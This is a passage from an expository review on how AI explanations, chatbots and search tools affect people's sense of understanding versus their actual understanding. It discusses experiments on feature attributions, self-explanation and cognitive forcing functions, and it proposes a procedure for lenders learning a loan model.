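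*Too humble for words*, a philosophical article, describes several similar results. Rabb and colleagues (2019) reviewed evidence that when the internet is available, people think they could answer more factual questions without it. Sloman and Rabb described natural phenomena to people and said either that experts understood the phenomena or that experts didn't. People rated their own ability to explain a phenomenon higher when they believed that experts could explain it. In one experiment, this happened only if the experts' explanations were accessible rather than secret.

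*Too humble for words* suggests that this confusion probably causes the original illusion too, because people know that somebody understands zippers. But somebody also knows the capital of every country, and people are much better at judging whether they know capitals. Access to other people's knowledge therefore doesn't fully explain why the illusion is larger for mechanisms. Another cause may also be needed, such as the difficulty of checking whether one could give a full explanation.

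The marketing researcher Adrian Ward compared people who answered quiz questions with and without Google. In one experiment, he told some of those without Google that they had got eight out of ten right, whatever their real score. *People attribute information they found online to their own memory*, an article on the psychology news site PsyPost, reports that Google users were as confident in their memory as people who believed this false score. The Google users seem to have treated a good result with Google as evidence of their own ability.

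Akgun and Toker (2025), in *Modeling Changes in Individuals' Cognitive Self-Esteem*, compared the same 164 students with and without access to search tools. The students rated their abilities more highly with access. Part of the increase may be justified, because the questionnaire covers the ability to find information as well as to think and remember, and search engines do help people find information. Akgun and Toker also report that students who began with lower ratings changed more, but regression to the mean could produce the same pattern.

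In the first experiment of *Mind or Machine?*, Hamilton, Ward and Yao (2025) found that a search engine raised people's ratings of their own mental abilities but a conversational agent did not, although both give access to knowledge. In the second, people who used an agent with humanlike features may even have rated themselves lower than people who thought alone. Their explanation is that a conversation makes it clearer whose knowledge is whose. Someone who asks an agent a question notices that something else answered it, whereas a list of search results has no obvious author.

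Hamilton and colleagues' study is the most direct evidence against the idea that chat makes people mistake access to information for their own knowledge, but they posted their data in November 2023, and people now use chatbots differently. Someone who has spent an hour writing a report with a chatbot may struggle to tell which ideas were hers. In *The LLM Fallacy*, Kim, Yu and Yi propose that people take work done with a language model as evidence of what they could do alone, which is similar to what Ward found with Google.

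Newer experiments show that AI users are overconfident, but don't isolate whether this is because they mistake the AI's ability for their own. PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* describes an experiment with 452 people, some of whom worked with AI. Those with AI overestimated their scores, even though they could earn a bonus for estimating them correctly. They may have known that the answers were the AI's and overestimated its accuracy instead.

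The technology news site The Next Web reports a more dramatic result in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*. Only 3% of people admitted they didn't know an answer when AI was available, compared with 44% when it wasn't. The article attributes this to the mere availability of AI. But accuracy also fell, from 27% to 9%, so many people must have adopted wrong answers from the AI. Someone who repeats an answer the AI just gave them has little reason to say they don't know, even if they are well aware that they didn't know it a minute earlier.

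These experiments all concern what people think they know about the world or their own abilities. A student who asks a chatbot about photosynthesis may overrate her understanding of photosynthesis without having any view about how the chatbot works. The closest test with explanations of an algorithm is still the one by Ostinelli and colleagues, in which people never opened the explanations. Its result fits the internet search experiments, although Ostinelli and colleagues attribute it to a feeling of control.

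### Chat and the work it saves

Chat may also feed the illusion by saving people the work that would show them what they don't know. In *Chatbot Memory*, participants wrote answers to essay questions in a single session, after either browsing the web or talking to a chatbot. The chatbot group reported a lower mental workload but remembered about as much as the web group.

Other researchers did find that people who learned from an AI's summary ended up with shallower knowledge than people who followed ordinary web links, even when both groups received the same facts, according to PsyPost's *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search*. Those who used links had to work out for themselves how the facts fitted together, as someone must do to explain a mechanism.

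Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, measured both how well people felt they understood and how much they learned. They had 85 people study an academic concept and solve a logic puzzle with one of four versions of a chatbot. People who used the standard version felt they understood a lot but learned the least. A version that gave guided hints led to the most learning. Another, based on "future-self explanations", took more effort, but its users' sense of their understanding was the closest to their actual understanding.

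Everyone in this experiment had a language model to consult, so access alone can't explain why the groups differed. How much thinking people did for themselves is a better candidate, which fits the theory that people overrate their understanding because they lack practice. But the versions differed in several ways at once, and each group had only about 21 people. Participants were learning about a concept and a puzzle, so it is also uncertain whether hints would improve people's judgement of how well they understand the AI itself.

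### Matching causes to displays

The table lists the most likely links between the main kinds of explanation and the causes above. A link is inferred from resemblance if the explanation only looks like something that produces the illusion in other settings.

| Display | Possible cause of the illusion | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | People mistake seeing the chart for remembering what it shows | Resemblance only |
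| Feature attribution | People mistake knowing the features for knowing how the model combines them | Resemblance. The private lenders misjudged interactions, but nobody varied the cause |
| Feature attribution | The numbers add up, so the explanation looks complete | Resemblance only |
| Counterfactual | People mistake knowing how to change the result for knowing how the model works | Resemblance only |
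| Written rationale | A finished argument looks like a complete explanation of the model | Resemblance. Palod and colleagues found that people credited such arguments with explaining a model that had not written them |
| Written rationale | Text that is easy to read feels like understanding | Not isolated. Text added to charts raised felt understanding, but it also added information |
| Chat | People mistake access to knowledge for having it | Tested for people's own abilities. Hamilton and colleagues found no increase |
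| Chat | People get no practice because the chatbot does the thinking | Partly tested by Eleftheriou and colleagues, but for study topics |
| Any explanation behind a link | People mistake access to the explanation for having understood it | Ostinelli and colleagues isolated the effect of availability, but not the reason for it |

No experiment isolates the cause of an illusion about the model for any of the four main displays. Some authors still treat the cause as established. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), an article on people who ask chatbots for life advice, argues that language models easily create an illusion of understanding because they can arrange a problem into a neat chain of reasons and use examples close to the user's experience. This is plausible, but the article supports it with Rozenblit and Keil's work on devices and Chromik and colleagues' lending experiment, neither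 of which involved a chatbot.

The resemblance can also be misleading. A feature attribution chart displays the parts of a decision, so it could resemble either a bicycle, which would predict that it raises people's sense of understanding, or a dismantled stapler, which would predict that it lowers it.

### Changes that would tell the causes apart

Each cause implies a different remedy, so researchers could find out which causes matter by changing one aspect of a display at a time. If lenders mistake what they can see on the chart for what they remember, they should rate their understanding lower once the chart is taken away. Asking them a more precise question should lower their ratings even with the chart in view if they mistake knowing the features for knowing how the model combines them.

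A single experiment could test both. Researchers would show everyone the same Shapley values, then remove the chart for half of the participants. Within each half, some would rate how well they understand the model, and the others how well they could explain the way its features combine. Suppose these were the average ratings out of 7:

| | General question | Question about how features combine |
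|---|---|---|
| Chart in view | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Chart removed | 4.9 | 3.9 |

Suppose the more precise question lowers ratings by a full point, while removing the chart hardly changes them. That would favour confusion about the kind of knowledge as the cause. If removing the chart lowered ratings by a point and the question made no difference, the results would instead favour the confusion of seeing with remembering.

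If the problem is that people can't tell when an explanation is complete, it should help to list what the explanation leaves out, such as the effect of changing a feature. Xuan and colleagues found a hint of this when people rated Shapley values as less detailed after a chatbot had pointed out their limits. If the theory about practice is right, a list shouldn't help, because it gives people no experience of getting stuck. People who had repeatedly tried to explain other models should instead give lower first ratings to a new one, whatever its display looked like.

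Abstract thinking should contribute less to the illusion when an explanation describes a particular applicant in concrete terms. "He missed three payments last year" should create a smaller illusion than "He has a poor credit history", even if both are equally informative about the model.

Simplifying a crowded chart should reduce the illusion if people overrate themselves because they have no capacity left to check what they know, but increase it if they mistake ease of reading for understanding. The chatbot results fit the second explanation better, because chatbots lowered people's workload in one experiment, and in another the standard chatbot left people feeling they understood a lot when they had learned little. But the two experiments used different tasks, and neither varied ease on its own.

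If access is the cause, an explanation that people can open but don't should raise their ratings about as much as one they read. Ratings should fall when people learn that the explanation will become unavailable, or that the company keeps it secret. They might also fall if the display makes it obvious that the knowledge belongs to someone else, as the humanlike agent may have done. None of these changes would make the explanation clearer or more accurate.

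Projecting their own reasoning onto judges and doctors seems to make people overestimate how well they understand them, and it could reverse the effect of a humanlike agent. A chatbot with a name and a friendly manner might remind a lender that it has information she lacks, but also lead her to assume that it weighs loan applications as she would. This could lower her rating of how well she understands lending and raise her rating of how well she understands the chatbot, so researchers should ask for the two ratings separately.

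All of these tests also need to measure actual understanding. Zemla and Corral's photographs of exposed parts lowered students' ratings of their own understanding by more than a point, but the students never had to show what they knew about the devices. Some may have known how a stapler works and rated themselves too low after seeing its parts. A picture of a hundred decision trees could likewise make a lender underrate her understanding of a model, even if she had correctly worked out how it treats most of her applicants.

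## Asking users to explain the model in their own words

The original experiments suggest a remedy, because people who tried to explain a zipper noticed what they didn't know. A bank could have its lenders write out how the loan model decides before they rely on it. A lender who did this might rate her understanding lower. She might also understand the model better, for instance if she noticed she couldn't say how dependents affect the risk and went back to check. And she might make better decisions, such as overruling the model when it is wrong. These effects can occur separately. If she only lowers her rating from 5 to 3, she will predict the model's decisions no better than before.

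For AI models, the evidence shows only that explaining the model can lower people's ratings of their own understanding, and only when they make an effort. In the loan study by Chromik and colleagues, writing about the model significantly lowered these ratings among supervised participants but not among online participants. Everyone in the study wrote an explanation, so we can't tell whether writing helped them predict the model's output. The evidence that explaining improves understanding or performance comes from people who were learning something else, such as an academic concept or a piece of code.

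### How explaining could help or mislead

Self-explanation is education researchers' term for learners explaining material to themselves. Eleftheriou and colleagues cite work by Chi and colleagues, who began studying this in the 1980s and found that students who explained ideas to themselves did better on tests. Explaining helped the students notice gaps and connect new concepts. In 2013, McEldoon and colleagues found that prompting students to explain during maths problems improved their conceptual understanding more than extra practice did. Extra practice is a demanding comparison because explaining takes time that students could spend practising.

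Explainable AI researchers soon took up the idea. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the American defence research agency DARPA, pointed out that experimenters often leave users to explain the system to themselves without acknowledging it. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) proposed a scorecard for judging how well a system helps users do this.

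Trying to explain something can make people more critical of a bad explanation they have read. In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (2025), Cruz and Lombrozo studied circular explanations, such as the claim that candy gives off light when crushed because crushing it produces light. People found these explanations more satisfying when they included jargon such as "charged leptons". In one experiment, 512 people rated circular explanations, tried to write their own and then rated the originals again. Ratings fell by 0.42 points for the versions with jargon but rose by 0.13 for the plain ones.

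In another of their experiments, with 1,026 people, trying to answer a follow-up question made jargon less appealing in circular explanations, but there was no sign of this in complete ones. People had therefore not simply become harsher about everything they read. If the same holds for AI, trying to explain a model might make lenders less impressed by empty rationales but not by informative ones.

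But this remedy can fail. A lender in a hurry may write two vague sentences and learn nothing from them, as many of the online participants may have done. A lender who tries hard but gets stuck may lose confidence in things she does understand, such as that missed payments raise the predicted risk. Meyers and colleagues found that failing to explain one thing also lowers people's ratings of how well they understand unrelated things.

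She may also write a fluent account that is wrong. For example, the lender who had seen only self-employed people from the city and employees from the countryside could write that self-employment and living in the countryside both raise the risk. The model gives self-employed people in the countryside a low risk, but her account has no obvious gap and fits what she has seen, so writing it could make her more confident. Nobody seems to have tested how often this happens with AI models, but people who drew a bicycle chain in the wrong place hardly lowered their ratings of their own understanding afterwards.

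### Whether the lower ratings spread and last

A bank would also want to know whether the effect of one exercise lasts. Wilson, a psychologist at Lehigh University, studied this in two experiments with students. In the first, the one with twelve household devices, ratings fell further for the six devices people had not explained than for the six they had. Harder devices don't account for the larger drop, because two groups explained opposite halves of the list and first ratings were about the same for explained and unexplained devices.

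Among the 69 people analyzed, those who considered their explanations 10 percentage points more complete tended to lower their ratings of the explained devices by about 0.36 points less. The drop in ratings for unexplained devices had no clear link to the quality of the explanations, so there is no sign that the lower ratings spread to the right devices.

In the second experiment, 133 people came to the laboratory twice, 7 to 10 days apart. In the first session, they rated the same twelve devices, explained six and re-rated those six. In the second session, they rated all twelve again along with six new devices, such as a bicycle and a washing machine. They then explained half of the eighteen.

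When people returned, their ratings of the devices they had explained were slightly higher than at the end of the first session, but still well below their original ratings. The table shows the ratings in the second session for the devices that people explained that day:

| What people did with the device in the first session | Rating on return | Rating after explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Rated and explained it | 3.13 | 2.93 |
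| Rated it only | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Nothing, because it was new | 2.91 | 2.82 |

When participants returned, their ratings did not differ significantly between the three kinds of device. Explaining the devices lowered the ratings again, although the drop for new devices was not significant. Wilson concludes that explaining has lasting effects that extend to devices people have not rated before.

The lower ratings clearly lasted, but the cause is less certain. No group returned after only rating the devices, so some of the drop could come from answering the same question again. Everyone who rated the new devices had taken part in the first session, so we don't know whether 2.91 is unusually low for those devices. By the second session, people also knew they would soon have to explain some of the devices, which could make anyone more cautious. Regression to the mean also remains possible, although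 Wilson argues that the lasting drop rules it out. If the first ratings had been too high by chance, ratings a week later would be lower too.

Between the sessions, 22 participants looked up how at least one of the devices worked. A lower rating could lead to better understanding by prompting people to look things up, although some of these participants might have done so anyway.

Users can also just think about whether they could explain something, which takes less effort than writing an explanation. Wilson describes 2016 experiments by Johnson and colleagues in which this also lowered ratings, though less than writing did. The effect was larger for complex devices such as a vacuum cleaner than for simple ones such as Velcro. But people may judge their ability poorly if they have just read an AI's answer. In *Overconfidence without Understanding*, 102 students predicted how well they could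 explain the answers to four questions, some after getting explanations from a version of ChatGPT. The paper reports that these explanations increased the illusion.

### Explaining what an AI has produced

In an experiment by Eleftheriou and colleagues, one version of the chatbot answered a question and then asked users to explain what they had understood. It gave them feedback and decided whether to ask again. Users typically explained their understanding only about once per task.

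On the task of learning an academic concept, these users rated their understanding at 4.32 out of 5, compared with 4.65 for users of the standard chatbot. A researcher graded their actual understanding at 2.36 out of 3, compared with 1.90. On a 0-to-1 scale, the gap between felt and actual understanding was 0.04 for these users and 0.28 for users of the standard chatbot. About two-thirds of that difference comes from higher grades and a third from lower ratings, so these users appear to have learned more as well as become more modest.

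However, the difference in grades was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (*p* = 0.073). Unlike the standard chatbot, the version that asked for explanations also gave shorter answers and offered quizzes and summaries. On the logic puzzle, the improvement from asking for explanations was also not significant (*p* = 0.097), while the improvement from guided hints was (*p* = 0.002).

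It is unclear whether explaining took longer. Eleftheriou and colleagues write that explaining made people significantly faster on the concept task, but the test statistic has the same sign as the statistics for other measures that increased, which suggests it slowed them down.

Stronger evidence comes from programming. Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, had 78 novices build a web app for choosing university courses. A third worked without AI, and a third could use code from Claude 3.5 Sonnet freely. The rest had to teach the code back, explaining in their own words how it worked before they could add it to the app. A second model, GPT-4o, scored each explanation from 1 to 5. Anyone who scored below 3 got guiding questions and had to try again.

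Sankaranarayanan then took the AI away and put a bug into each participant's app. A newly added course appeared on the screen but vanished when the page reloaded. Participants had 30 minutes to fix the bug.

| Group | Average time to build the app | Automatic test score for the app | Fixed the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 88.4 minutes | 65.2% | 18 of 26 (69%) |
| AI without restrictions | 48.2 minutes | 92.4% | 6 of 26 (23%) |
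| AI with required explanations | 64.6 minutes | 89.1% | 16 of 26 (62%) |

The requirement added about 16 minutes and hardly affected the quality of the app, but 16 people could repair it afterwards, compared with 6 without the requirement. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The benefit may be narrower than it looks, because people had practised explaining the part of the code that later broke. The prompt asked how the code handled "state updates", meaning changes to the app's record of things such as chosen courses, and the bug affected those updates. People also got feedback and spent more time on the code, and Sankaranarayanan acknowledges that the delay itself might have helped.

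The checks did make it harder to get by with little effort. People needed 2.4 attempts on average before an explanation passed, and 62% of the rejected explanations merely repeated the request to the AI or the names in the code. But 72% of people at first called the requirement annoying or an obstacle.

GPT-4o could judge these explanations because it could read the code. A language model checking a lender's explanation of a random forest would lack that advantage unless it could run the forest. Otherwise, it might approve an explanation that only sounds plausible, such as the one about self-employment and the countryside.

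### Deciding or predicting before seeing the answer

Another way to make people think is to have them commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), they come from medicine and aviation; a doctor, for example, may have to consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing functions reduced overreliance on AI compared with ordinary explanations, but people tended to find the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome.

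*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises later results, which are mixed. When people made one-off decisions, forcing functions reduced overreliance more dependably than explanations did. But in an experiment with 373 participants on psychiatric assessments of violence risk, three forcing functions failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. They did especially little for people who don't enjoy thinking hard, who may need help most.

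This is the most direct evidence on decisions, but it doesn't show that people understood the AI better. A lender who first decides for herself whether an applicant will repay may resist a bad prediction without knowing how the model made it. A test of her understanding would ask her to predict the model's output, which may differ from her own view.

*Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods* (2024) tested such predictions with people who taught a system by demonstrating a task. Those who received explanatory feedback while teaching became better at predicting the system but no more certain of their predictions, which is the opposite of amplifying the illusion. People also predicted better after the teaching task than before it, even without this feedback, so experience with the system helped too.

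### Explaining compared with a prediction test and feedback

Explaining the model can show a lender only the gaps she notices herself. She can also discover that something she was sure of is wrong if she predicts the model's outputs and then sees the answers. People often need this help. In Schuff and colleagues' experiment with restaurant reviews, adding randomness made people's predictions worse without making the program seem less predictable to them.

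The loan study comes closest to directly comparing written explanations with test feedback. Online participants took 3.3 minutes on the prediction test and about twice as long to write, but they lowered their ratings substantially only after seeing their test results. For people working alone, feedback was therefore much more effective and probably quicker. Supervised participants lowered their ratings more after writing (0.65 points) than after seeing their results (0.37 points). But everyone wrote first, so the supervised group had less overrating left to correct when they saw their results.

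The results screen showed each participant's answers next to the model's predictions and the Shapley values for each applicant. Seeing it may have taught participants something about the model, but the study had no second test to check this. Some participants may also have lowered their ratings too far, since eight questions are too few to show reliably who understands the model.

Explaining can offset another weakness of a test. In the experiment with curves, some people predicted well without being able to name the rule. They would not know from their success what to expect from an unusual curve. Someone who has written down a rule can work out where it should apply and check those cases. In 2019, Mueller and colleagues recommended a similar combination for research, in which users first predict an AI's decisions and then discuss their predictions in an interview.

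### A procedure for the loan model

A bank could combine the two methods as follows:

| Step | What the lender does | Whether researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Studies explained predictions and tries out changes in the simulator | Yes, in the loan study, but without a comparison group |
| 2 | Closes the table and writes 50 to 100 words on how the features combine, marking any gaps | Partly. Writing lowered ratings under supervision, but only experiments on devices asked people to mark gaps |
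| 3 | Uses her account to predict the model's output for new applicants | Partly. The loan study included predictions, but nobody chose the applicants to test what a participant had written |
| 4 | Compares her predictions with the model's | Yes. This lowered felt understanding, but nobody measured whether it improved predictions |
| 5 | Corrects her account and predicts a fresh set of applicants | Not with the loan model. Some people learned to predict simpler systems from repeated feedback |
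| 6 | In daily work, judges each applicant before seeing the model's prediction | In other kinds of decision, with mixed results |
| 7 | Uses the simulator to check any applicant of a kind she has mispredicted | No |

The third step is meant to catch a fluent but wrong account. If a lender writes that more dependents always raise the risk, a colleague could pick several pairs of applicants who differ only in their number of dependents. The pairs should cover both employees and self-employed people, with both good and bad credit histories. If the predicted risk rises with more dependents in some pairs and falls in others, the lender knows which sentence to correct. She can keep the parts of her account that passed, which should limit the general doubt that a failed explanation can cause.

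The bank should use more than eight applicants. With 20 applicants and five ranges of risk to choose from, someone who guessed would get eight or more right only about 3% of the time. Eight right answers would therefore suggest that a lender knows something about the model, but she would still be wrong about most applicants. The set should also include applicants the model got wrong, because otherwise she could do well by judging them herself.

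The first three steps took supervised participants in the loan study about 28 minutes, with only eight predictions. That is not much time for someone who will use the model every day, but it is too long for a customer who wants to understand one refusal.

Nobody has tested the whole procedure. To find out whether it is worth the time, a bank could randomly assign half of its lenders to follow it and have the rest spend the same amount of time exploring the model with the simulator. Both groups would then rate their understanding, predict the model's output for the same new applicants, and decide when to follow the model. If the lenders who followed the procedure rated their understanding lower but predicted and decided no better, the procedure would have made them more modest but no better at using the model.
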